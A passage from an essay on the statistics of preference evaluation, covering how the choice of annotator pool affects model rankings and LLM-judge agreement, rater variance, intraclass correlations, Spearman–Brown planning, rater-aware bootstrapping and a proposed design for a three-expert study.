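Jha regards the 9.2% as a minimum because unanimous items tend to be easy. When Jha included every item and applied various tie-break rules to the split groups, the share of items with opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%. The 2.5% comes from counting every split as a tie, which divides the same roughly 265 reversals by all 10,461 items. Four of the five approaches, including the main analysis, produced the same ranking of the models. The fifth changed the rank of four of the six models, which Jha attributes to how that rule interacts with a dataset in which the second response wins far more often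 than the first.

### Why the rankings did not change

A model's win rate, and therefore its ranking, depends on the balance between reversals in its favour and reversals against it, which can be nearly even when there are many reversals. Suppose crowdworkers prefer model X on 550 of 1,000 comparisons, and experts judging the same 1,000 comparisons reverse the winner on 92. If 46 reversals go each way, X still wins 550. If 60 go against X and 32 go for it, X wins 522, and its win rate falls by 2.8 percentage points.

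In MultiPref, replacing expert labels with crowd labels changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Two neighbouring models swap places if the lower one gains on the higher one by more than the gap between them. Jha estimates that the difference between two models' changes has a standard deviation of 2.6 points, so two models less than 4.3 points apart have at least a 5% chance of swapping.

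The gaps between neighbours on the MultiPref leaderboard were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. The two models 0.8 points apart had a 38% chance of swapping places but did not. Six models make 15 pairs to put in order. The confidence interval for MultiPref includes a ranking with one pair reversed, and the interval for MT-Bench includes one with two pairs reversed.

Jha then asked what would happen on a longer leaderboard whose models were spread evenly over the same range of about 20 points. The chance for one pair comes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2.6 points:

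| Models | Gap between neighbours | Chance that one pair swaps | Chance that at least one pair swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 6% | 0.28 |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 20% | 0.86 |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 34% | 0.9997 |

Six models have five neighbouring pairs, so the last column is 1 − 0.937⁵, or 0.28. By this arithmetic, a 28-model leaderboard like HUMAINE would almost certainly change somewhere if a different pool judged it. The change might be minor, since a swap between the 19th and 20th models counts as much as a new leader.

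The calculation assumes that the changes in win rate are normally distributed, unrelated between models and just as large on a longer leaderboard. It also assumes that the models are evenly spaced, but real leaderboards have clusters of closely matched models, so Jha calls the estimates lower bounds. But the standard deviation of 1.9 points comes from only six models, and its 95% interval runs from about 1.2 to 4.7.

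Jha trusts the extrapolation because resampling the MultiPref items separately also gave a 28% chance of at least one change among six models. However, the two figures describe different leaderboards, since the formula assumes that every gap is 4.0 points and one gap on the real leaderboard is 0.8. If that pair alone has a 38% chance of swapping, the chance of at least one change on the whole leaderboard must be at least 38%. Applying the formula to the real gaps gives more than 60%, so the match at 28% looks like a coincidence.

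The resampling also varies only the items and keeps the same raters, so it does not measure the effect of changing raters. The 0.86 for ten models is therefore a rough figure. We can still safely conclude that putting more models in the same range makes swaps more likely, and that six widely spaced models are a weak test of whether the pool matters.

### How much of the difference is noise

MultiPref assumes that raters within each group do not vary. This is wrong, because the two experts on an item disagreed 50.1% of the time. With that much disagreement, two pairs of raters from the same pool would also often reach different labels.

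In a simple model, experts and crowdworkers are interchangeable, and every rater gives an item's most popular label two thirds of the time and each of the other two labels one sixth of the time. Any two raters then disagree on half the items, as the experts did. When both pairs are unanimous, they still give different labels 20% of the time. If the most popular label is a win for one of the responses, they name opposite winners 10% of the time. The observed figures were 23.6% and 9.2%.

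Noise alone could therefore produce nearly all of the difference between the pools. The model is crude because it treats every item as equally hard. If everyone agreed on a quarter of the items and guessed among the three labels on the rest, two raters would again disagree half the time. But on items where the pair from each pool was unanimous, the two pairs would differ only 17% of the time and name opposite winners 6% of the time. Both versions of the model also assume that crowdworkers disagree with each other as often as experts do, but Jha does not report how often crowdworkers disagree.

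Dividing one pool in half and comparing the halves in the same way would separate noise from a real difference. This needs at least four raters from the same pool on each item, and MultiPref has two. But its existing labels allow a close substitute, which uses the items where two of the four raters chose the first response and two chose the second. There are three ways to divide four people into two pairs, and only one puts the two votes for the first response together. If experts and crowdworkers are interchangeable, those two votes should come from the same group on a third of these items. A much higher share would show that the two groups judge differently.

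Jha makes neither comparison. *Whose Gold?* also does not include the agreement between one expert and one crowdworker, which Wong and colleagues' formula requires to account for noise within each pool.

The win rates provide some evidence of a real difference between the pools. If the six models appear equally often, each is in about 3,500 comparisons. Random disagreement at the rate found under the leaderboard's tie-break rule would then change a model's win rate with a standard deviation of about 1 point. The observed standard deviation was 1.9 points, which chance would rarely produce. The pools may differ in taste, or one may be less careful, which would pull every model's win rate in that pool towards 50%.

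Zheng and colleagues measured ordinary disagreement on MT-Bench with 58 labellers, mostly graduate students. Two labellers gave different answers on 33% to 37% of comparisons, and the published counts imply that they named opposite winners on about 12%. The authors and the recruited experts differed on 30.5% and named opposite winners on 8.5%, so they disagreed no more often than two individual labellers did.

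This comparison is rough because Jha left out items that split a group. However, MT-Bench has only about 1.4 votes per comparison, so a group's "unanimous" label is probably often one person's vote. There is no sign in the data that the authors applied a different standard from outside experts, although they had built one of the six models. A slight bias towards their own model could easily go unnoticed with only 246 items.

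### Which people an LLM judge agrees with

Because the usual check on an LLM judge works item by item, a different pool can change the judge's score even if the ranking of models stays the same. Jha tested this with three open-weight judges, which each labelled 2,500 MultiPref items twice, with the responses in both orders. On items where a judge gave the same verdict both times, the results were:

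| Judge | Items | Matched experts | Matched crowd | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 1,383 | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1,884 | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 points |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 1,904 | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 points |

The first judge agrees with humans 54% or 47% of the time, depending on which annotators the researchers hired. This difference matters because claims that a judge is as good as a person often rest on small margins. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 matched human verdicts on MT-Bench 85% of the time, while humans matched each other 81% of the time, excluding ties. That four-point lead is about the size of the difference between pools in Jha's test.

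The size of that difference is uncertain. In the analysis Jha chose in advance, which kept all the items, the judges favoured the crowd by only 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and the confidence interval reached zero for two of them. An early run of the second judge on half as many items was also inconclusive. All three judges favoured the crowd in both analyses, but three models from two companies cannot represent LLM judges in general.

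Jha suggests that the judges may have learned crowdworkers' preferences from their training data, but could not test this. The crowd labels may instead be less noisy. Suppose one response in each pair is better, the judge picks it 80% of the time, and errors are independent. If the crowd label is right 75% of the time and the expert label 65%, the judge matches the crowd on 65% of items and the experts on 59%. The judge then agrees more with the crowd even though all three apply the same standard.

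Jha considered an explanation of this kind but withdrew it, because it predicts that the most consistent judge will have the largest difference, and the table shows the opposite. But that pattern disappears when all the items are included, so it is a weak reason to reject the explanation. The crowdworkers' agreement with each other would be more informative.

Some technical choices changed the judges' verdicts more than the choice of annotator pool changed the scores. Swapping the order of the responses made the judges reverse their preference on 24% to 45% of items. When Jha changed only one judge's required answer format, that judge gave the same label on just 47% of 500 items.

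In other studies, the models were closer to the experts. Kumar and colleagues' judge, whose prompt included the experts' scores, agreed more with the experts than with the crowd on 20 of 21 attributes. Its median kappa was 0.60 with the experts and 0.30 with the crowd. This partly shows that instructions can determine which group a judge agrees with. The judge also tended to agree more with the experts on attributes where the experts agreed more with each other. Across the 21 attributes, the correlation between the judge's kappa with the experts and the experts' kappa with each other was 0.67. The same correlation for the crowd's kappa with the experts was 0.17.

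*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* reports similar results for text-coding tasks taken from published papers. On both easy and hard tasks, the models agreed with the human coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other. The 165 crowdworkers, who each coded 20 texts, agreed with the coders less. In contrast, an older result reported by Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* was that human annotators matched domain experts about 70% of the time and AI annotators about 64%.

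A fair test also scores a person the same way as the model judge. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) does this for three software-engineering benchmarks, and the best model judges scored below the matched human overall. On items where people disagreed, GPT-4 had seemed to beat people at rating how well a commit message explains why a program was changed. Its lead shrank when the researchers held out one human rater and scored that person against the others' pooled ratings too. On another attribute the model kept its lead, but a human judge showed a similar gap when the researchers selected items by rater disagreement. Neither result shows that the model was better at settling disputed cases.

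### When a result carries over

Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used two pools of annotators to test *PrefGen*, which generates images to suit a particular user's taste. Fifteen experts in visual design saw a user's past likes and dislikes, then chose which of two new images suited that user better. They preferred PrefGen in more than 63% of comparisons with each rival. Fifty crowdworkers made 900 comparisons with six rivals and preferred PrefGen 79% to 97% of the time.

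Experts and crowdworkers preferred the same winner, but by different margins. Mo and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers relied more on obvious cues such as colour and style. The agreement on the winner is not very impressive, because even the experts' 63% is 13 points above an even split. Changing the pool would need to have a far larger effect than it did in MultiPref to reverse that preference.

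Two pools can also agree on something that neither judges well. In another test, Mo and colleagues asked ten experts which of two images a real user had preferred. The experts were right 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With simulated users, whose tastes followed a written profile, people were right 99% of the time. Agreement between the two pools is therefore good evidence that PrefGen follows visible patterns in a user's history, but weaker evidence that real users would like the result.

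In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) studied hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. The task was to apply a written definition, not to state a preference. Six crowdworkers labelled 1,200 comments, with at least three labelling each comment, and one expert relabelled 120 of them without seeing the crowd's answers. The expert's average kappa with a crowdworker was 0.65, while the crowdworkers' average kappa with each other was 0.47. This is what would happen if the expert and crowdworkers all applied the same standard and the expert made fewer mistakes.

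Part of the lead in kappa comes from which comments were sampled. In the expert's sample, 32% of comments were hostile, compared with 22% overall, and kappa tends to rise as the labels become more balanced. If all raters were equally accurate, this difference alone would raise a kappa of 0.47 to about 0.53. Calculating the crowd's kappa on the same 120 comments would give a fairer comparison.

The expert's disagreements with the crowd were also balanced. They differed on 14 comments, of which the expert labeled 6 hostile and the crowd majority labeled the other 8 hostile, so the totals were close, at 36 hostile comments for the expert and 38 for the crowd. Qwen3.5, one of the language models in the study, differed from the expert on 29 comments and labeled 26 of them hostile, which brought its total to 59. The model differed from the expert about twice as often as the crowd did, but its total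 was 23 higher than the expert's, while the crowd's was only 2 higher.

A single expert cannot show how much experts differ. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts who scored business proposals on qualities such as innovativeness and market size. A small language model gave exactly the same score as one expert 34% of the time, but matched another only 2% of the time. This suggests that the experts scored very differently, although some of the variation may come from how they used the scale or which proposals they saw. The paper does not report agreement between the experts. Giving the model the experts' own written criteria lowered its accuracy for seven of the nine.

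About three months later, some of the experts scored a set of proposals again. Of these scores, 37.5% stayed the same, 37.5% rose by one point, and 25% fell by one point. Lin and colleagues do not say how many scores this covers, and the percentages are possible with as few as eight. If a larger test confirmed them, some of the difference between an expert pool and a crowd pool would also appear between the same experts' scores on two dates.

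## How many raters a study needs, and what a panel of three can estimate

Suppose three raters each compare models X and Y on the same 500 prompts and prefer X 52% of the time on average. The 1,500 judgements come from only three people, which limits how precisely the study can estimate what other people would prefer.

### Splitting the uncertainty in a win rate

When every rater judges every item, the variance of the win rate has three parts:

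variance of the win rate = rater variance / raters + item variance / items + remainder / (raters × items)

*Rater variance* is how much people differ in their overall preference for X. *Item variance* is how much prompts differ in how strongly they favour X. The remaining variance is specific to one person's judgement of one prompt, and includes particular tastes and mistakes.

For example, the rater variance might be 0.0036, the item variance 0.10 and the remainder 0.146. These add up to about 0.25, the variance of a single choice between two evenly matched models. A rater variance of 0.0036 is a standard deviation of 0.06, so about two thirds of raters would prefer X between 46% and 58% of the time. The standard error is the square root of the total:

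| Raters | Items | Rater part | Item part | Remainder part | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 500 | 0.00120 | 0.00020 | 0.00010 | 0.039 |
| 3 | 5,000 | 0.00120 | 0.00002 | 0.00001 | 0.035 |
| 30 | 500 | 0.00012 | 0.00020 | 0.00001 | 0.018 |

Rater variance is less than 2% of the variance of a single choice, but it makes up 80% of the uncertainty in the first row. Only adding raters reduces that part, so using ten times as many items barely lowers the standard error, while using ten times as many raters cuts it by more than half. Treating the 1,500 judgements as independent would give a standard error of 0.013, a third of the correct value.

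The table also makes a panel of three look more precise than it is, because it assumes that the researchers know the rater variance. They have to estimate it from three win rates, which leaves two degrees of freedom. If the three raters prefer X on 46%, 52% and 58% of prompts, the standard error from rater differences is 6/√3, or about 3.5 percentage points. With two degrees of freedom, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 4.30 instead of the usual 1.96, so the interval runs from 37% to 67%, even before allowing for the choice of prompts. By the usual formula for normally distributed data, the true standard deviation between raters could be anywhere from 3 to 38 percentage points.

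The simulated data in *How many prompts, models, and runs?* show the same problem with three LLM judges. The estimated variance in how severely they score is 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. That estimate uses thousands of ratings, but from only three judges.

### A panel of three that could not rank eight systems

Sadab and Sakhawat found this problem in their own benchmark, in which three Bangla speakers rated emojis from eight systems. The conventional analysis, which compares differences between systems with the leftover variation in single ratings, showed a clear effect of system (F = 18.62) and significant differences in 19 of the 28 pairs. Sadab and Sakhawat then compared the differences between systems with the raters' disagreement about which systems were better. F fell to 0.59, and no pair differed significantly.

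The winner depended on which raters were on the panel. Dropping one rater put Claude 3 Haiku first, and dropping another put it last, partly because the raters differed in how much they liked emojis. Each extra emoji raised one rater's score by about a third of a point, raised another's by less than a tenth, and made almost no difference to the third's.

The raters also differed in generosity, with average scores of 2.86, 3.31 and 4.35 out of 5. This does not affect the ranking when every rater scores every system, because a generous rater raises all the scores equally. Generosity has no effect in a pairwise comparison, so the rater variance of a win rate comes only from differences in which model raters favour.

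Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that a reliable ranking would need 27 raters, and that with three raters no number of sentences would be enough. They are right about the sentences, but 27 is probably too low. Even if all eight systems were equally good, three raters with different tastes would give them different average scores. The observed differences are smaller than this effect alone would typically produce, so the standard estimate of the true variance between systems is zero. Sadab and Sakhawat appear to have derived 27 from the raw variance of the eight averages, without subtracting the variance due to rater disagreement. A larger panel would first have to establish whether the systems differ at all.

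### Fixed and random raters

Of the two tests of the emoji ratings, the conventional one treats the raters as *fixed*, meaning the only people of interest, and the other treats them as *random*, meaning a sample from a wider group. Ratings from three experts can therefore give a precise estimate of those experts' own preferences but a very imprecise estimate of the preferences of experts in general.

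The same choice arises with the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), a common measure of reliability for numerical ratings. It is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between the items. For the average of k raters, ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, give this formula for agreement between random raters:

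ICC = item variance / (item variance + (rater variance + remainder)/k)

Because the raters give scores, rater variance here means differences in their severity. In the simulated human ratings from *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, the item variance is 0.871, the rater variance is 0.145 and the remaining variance is 0.391. The ICC is 0.62 for one rater and 0.83 for the average of three. A *consistency* ICC leaves out the rater variance, because severity does not matter if every rater scores every item and only the order counts. It is 0.69 for one rater and 0.87 for the average of three. In *Intraclass correlation*, Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019) recommend calculating both, because a consistency ICC well above the agreement ICC shows that some raters score systematically higher than others.

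Papers often identify the ICC only by a label from Shrout and Fleiss's *Intraclass correlations* (1979), which describes six forms. ICC(2,1) is agreement for a single rater from a random sample, and ICC(3,1) is consistency for a single fixed rater. These labels therefore combine two separate choices, random or fixed raters and agreement or consistency, which ten Hove and colleagues say many methods articles confuse. A later scheme has ten forms, four of which have no counterpart among the original six, according to a table in *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine*. Researchers should state in words whether the raters are fixed, whether differences in their severity count as error, and whether the figure is for one rater or an average.

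Ten Hove and colleagues argue that a reliability study should seldom, if ever, treat raters as fixed. The main exception in preference research is when the raters are the standard, such as a single expert who decides what counts as good output for a company's product. Treating raters as fixed also makes reliability look higher. In the simulated data, treating the three LLM judges as fixed raises the estimated reliability of their average from 0.93 to 0.98 for the same scores.

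An ICC also depends on which items a study includes. In *Evaluating AI chatbots for providing health advice on occupational sedentary behavior*, nine experts rated 60 responses from three sources, and the ICC for a single expert was 0.93. It was lower within each source, where the responses were more alike. A high ICC over a mixture of good and bad responses is therefore weak evidence that raters can distinguish between two of similar quality.

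### Generalizability theory

*Generalizability theory*, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed from the 1960s, extends the ICC to several sources of variation. A *generalizability study* estimates how much variance comes from raters, items, occasions and their combinations. A *decision study* uses those estimates to predict the reliability of other designs, as the table of standard errors does for a win rate. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, treat both raters and writing tasks as random, because an exam result should not depend on which examiner or task a student gets.

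The analyst must also decide whether the study measures the quality of single responses or of whole models. The signal is the differences between items in the first case and between models in the second. When the study compares models, the main obstacle is raters' disagreement about which model is better.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, takes the second approach to benchmarks scored by LLM judges. With a single judge and unlimited items, reliability can't exceed this value:

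maximum reliability = system variance / (system variance + system-by-judge variance)

When judges scored responses to MT-Bench questions from 0 to 5, the limit was 0.80 for a panel of six current judges and 0.60 when Anand added three others, one of them deliberately weak. When the judges compared pairs of responses instead, the limit rose to 0.986, because they differed much less about which system was better than about what score it deserved. This favors pairwise comparison, but the judges were LLMs, and people may differ more in which system they prefer. A system also won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first.

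Researchers need variance estimates before they can plan a study this way. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends a small pilot that varies everything the real study will vary. For human raters this means piloting with more than two or three people, even if each judges only a few dozen items.

### How many ratings make a reliable score

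If a study needs a dependable score for each response, the *Spearman–Brown formula* predicts the reliability of an average of k ratings from ρ, the reliability of one. It has the same form as Cronbach's alpha, with raters in place of items:

reliability of the average = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender (2026), in *PainterBench*, used it to plan a study in which crowdworkers rated the creativity of 3,000 drawings, most of them by AI agents. They wanted a reliability of at least 0.75. Solving the formula for k gives their rule, which rounds up to a whole number:

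k = 3(1 − ρ)/ρ

Earlier ratings of human drawings had a single-rater reliability of 0.39. At that level, an average rating with a reliability of 0.75 requires 3 × 0.61/0.39 = 4.7 raters, so five per drawing would be enough, while three would reach only 0.66.

Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender ran a pilot with 30 drawings instead of relying on the earlier figure, because their raters and drawings were different. The pilot gave an estimate of 0.33 for creativity, with a lower confidence bound of 0.21. They needed seven raters based on the estimate and twelve based on the lower bound, and they chose twelve. In the full study, the average of twelve ratings had a reliability of 0.80, which implies about 0.25 for a single rater. With seven raters, the reliability would have been only about 0.70.

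The number of raters needed can differ widely between attributes. Kara and Işık (2026), in *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, had three neurosurgeons from outside the author team rate 90 chatbot answers. The ICC for overall quality was 0.524 for one surgeon and 0.768 for the average of three, while the ICCs for relevance were 0.154 and 0.353. By the *PainterBench* rule, three surgeons are enough for quality. Relevance would need 17, and clarifying its definition would probably cost less than hiring 14 more neurosurgeons.

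Averaging removes errors that differ between raters but not a bias they all share, because the Spearman–Brown formula counts anything raters share as signal. Suppose everyone in a pool favours longer answers, and this adds five percentage points to model X's win rate. Those five points are hard to distinguish from the differences between people when the study has three raters, but a study with 300 will report a win rate that is five points too high, with a very small standard error. In the simulated data, the LLM judges' preference for length increased the apparent signal because their scores varied more between responses than the human scores did.

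### Keeping track of raters when resampling

Many researchers calculate confidence intervals and p-values by *bootstrapping*: they draw new datasets at random from the original one, with replacement, and see how much the result changes. Whether they resample items, raters or both determines which uncertainty they measure. Resampling only items, as Jha did with MultiPref, leaves out differences between raters.

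Pandita and colleagues used DICES, a dataset in which 123 people judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations, to test the effect of tracking which rater gave each rating. They simulated two models. Model A's responses came from the human ratings, and model B's came from the same ratings with 30% of them randomly altered. They checked whether a significance test could detect that A was closer to the human ratings. One version of the bootstrap drew whole raters and kept each person's ratings together across conversations. The other drew raters afresh for each conversation, as if nobody had judged more than one.

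With 5,000 ratings, 40 per conversation, the p-value for accuracy was 0.045 when the bootstrap tracked raters and 0.019 when it did not. Both are below the usual threshold of 0.05, but tracking raters matters more when the models are closer. With only 20% of model B's ratings altered, the difference in accuracy was significant at 25,000 ratings when the bootstrap ignored raters, but still not significant at 50,000 when it tracked them.

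They found a similar effect in social media comments that crowdworkers had rated for toxicity in batches of 20, with the same raters for every comment in a batch. When the bootstrap accounted for the batches, the number of ratings needed for significance rose from 500 to 2,500 for accuracy and from 500 to 1,000 for mean absolute error.

Even when a study tracks raters, a bootstrap gives too narrow an interval for a panel of three, because it can only resample those three people. In the earlier example with win rates of 46%, 52% and 58%, no resampled panel can have an average below 46% or above 58%. Each extreme occurs in one of 27 draws, or 3.7% of the time. That is more than the 2.5% a 95% interval leaves out at each end, so the bootstrap interval for the raters is 46% to 58%. The interval with two degrees of freedom was 37% to 67%. With so few raters, the wider interval better reflects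 the uncertainty, and the three separate win rates are more informative than either interval.

### More items or more ratings per item

A study with money for 1,500 judgements could collect one on each of 1,500 items or three on each of 500. Published advice conflicts on which is better.

In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) recommend one rating per item. They wanted to know which study designs would produce the same ranking of translation systems if repeated. Professional translators marked errors in translations of 181 documents, with three translators on each document, and Riley and colleagues simulated smaller studies by sampling from these ratings. They counted a ranking as stable only if every significant difference in one study had the same direction in the next. Rating a set of documents once consistently produced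 more stable rankings than rating half as many twice.

In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024; conference proceedings 2026), Homan, Korn and colleagues found benefits from as many as 100 ratings per item at a fixed budget. They simulated ratings that resembled real data on toxic and offensive posts, and tested whether they could distinguish a model that rated like the human pool from a slightly distorted one. Their main measure, mean absolute error, is the distance between a model's average rating of an item and the human average. If only three people rate an item, the human average is noisy and makes a poor target. With 1,000 items, they needed at least 25 ratings per item to find a significant difference.

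The two teams estimated different things. Riley and colleagues averaged each system's scores over all the documents, so noise on a single document mattered little. Homan and colleagues needed a good estimate for every item, except when they counted the items on which one model was closer than the other to the human average. For that count, more items with fewer ratings each worked better, because they only needed to know which model was closer on each item. Their simulation also increased the number of responses from each model along with the number of human ratings, so part of the benefit of more ratings per item came from averaging out randomness in the models.

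A smaller set of results also favours spreading the budget across items. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) used three datasets of emotion labels and found that a second extra label on an item improved predictions less than half as much as the first. In all 15 budget comparisons, spreading labels across items beat concentrating them.

For a win rate, the variance formula leads to the same advice as Riley and colleagues give, but it also shows that the number of different people matters more. If every rater judges an equal share of the items, the remainder is divided by the total number of judgements. With the earlier variances, 1,500 judgements give:

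| Design | Ratings per item | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 raters, 500 items | 3 | 0.039 |
| 3 raters, 1,500 items | 1 | 0.037 |
| 30 raters, 500 items | 3 | 0.020 |
| 30 raters, 1,500 items | 1 | 0.017 |

Moving from three ratings per item to one lowers the standard error only slightly. Dividing the same work among 30 people instead of three roughly halves the standard error and takes no more judging time, though recruiting and training them takes extra work. Neither research team tested this directly. Riley and colleagues drew every simulated study from the same pool of six or seven translators per language pair, so their stability figures do not show whether a new pool would agree. Homan and colleagues ignored which ratings came from the same person, which they list as a limitation.

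*Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* suggests how many raters a large leaderboard may need. The ranking closely matched the full study's with about 200 raters for five speech systems and about 100 for seven. Each added rater also brought more judgements, so these figures do not separate the effect of more raters from the effect of more judgements.

Riley and colleagues' clearest result was that giving all the translations of a document to the same rater roughly doubled stability for English–German, compared with assigning them freely. A pairwise comparison of two models does this automatically. In a study of several models, it is worth giving one rater all the comparisons for a prompt, so that differences between raters are not mistaken for differences between models.

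### A design for a team with three experts

Suppose a team wants to compare two models and has three experts, each with time for 250 comparisons. The team can also recruit 20 other qualified people to judge 25 each. The following design would use the raters' time well.

The team draws 550 prompts. All three experts judge the same 100, chosen at random, and divide the other 450 equally, so each judges 250. The shared prompts are mixed in with the rest so that the experts don't know which ones their colleagues also judge. With the variances used above, the standard error for these three experts' win rate is 2.1 percentage points. It would be 1.8 with no shared prompts and 2.4 if all three judged the same 250, so sharing 100 adds little error. The shared prompts give only a rough estimate of kappa, but it is good enough to reveal a serious disagreement.

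**Outside raters.** Each of the 20 outsiders judges 25 of the shared prompts, so every shared prompt gets five outside judgements. The outsiders work only from the written instructions and do not know what the team expects to find. Because both groups judge the same prompts, differences between prompts cancel out when the team compares the two groups' win rates. If the outsiders' variances are similar to those in the example, the difference in win rates has a standard error of about 3 points. The team would then usually detect a gap of 9 points but often miss one of 5.

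The outsiders also provide a better basis for a claim about experts in general. Their win rate has a standard error of about 4 points, about the same as for the three experts treated as a random sample. But it comes from 20 people, so the multiplier for a 95% interval is about 2.1 instead of 4.3. If the team did not need to compare the two groups, it could give the outsiders 500 different prompts and reduce their standard error to 2.6 points. Twenty-five judgements per person are too few to measure rater variance well, because the estimate would have a standard error of about 0.003, nearly as large as the variance itself (0.0036).

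The team reports one confidence interval for its three experts and another for the wider pool. For the experts, it resamples prompts, keeping all judgements of a prompt together and drawing separately from the shared and divided prompts. This interval describes these three people's preferences over similar prompts. For the wider pool, the team resamples both prompts and outside raters, keeping each person's judgements together. If several prompts come from one conversation, it resamples whole conversations.

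Alternatively, the team can use a statistical model with random effects for raters and prompts, which works well when raters judge different subsets. In *How to Estimate Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Interrater Reliability*, ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark compared three ways of estimating reliability from data with such planned gaps, and preferred maximum likelihood with simulated confidence intervals. With any method, the team should also publish each expert's win rate and the result with each expert left out, so that readers can see whether leaving out one person changes the winner.

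The released data file has one row per judgement, with codes for the rater and the prompt, the two models, which response appeared first, the choice and any tie. It records whether the rater was an author, another expert on the team or an outsider, and which version of the instructions they used. Labels that raters changed after a discussion appear in both their original and final forms. Each rater keeps the same code throughout so that analysts can separate rater variance from the remaining variance. When there are only three experts and the paper names them, codes do little to conceal who made each judgement, so the team should get the experts' consent before rating starts. Another group can then recruit more raters for the same prompts and add their judgements to the file, which would reduce the largest source of uncertainty without repeating the experts' work.
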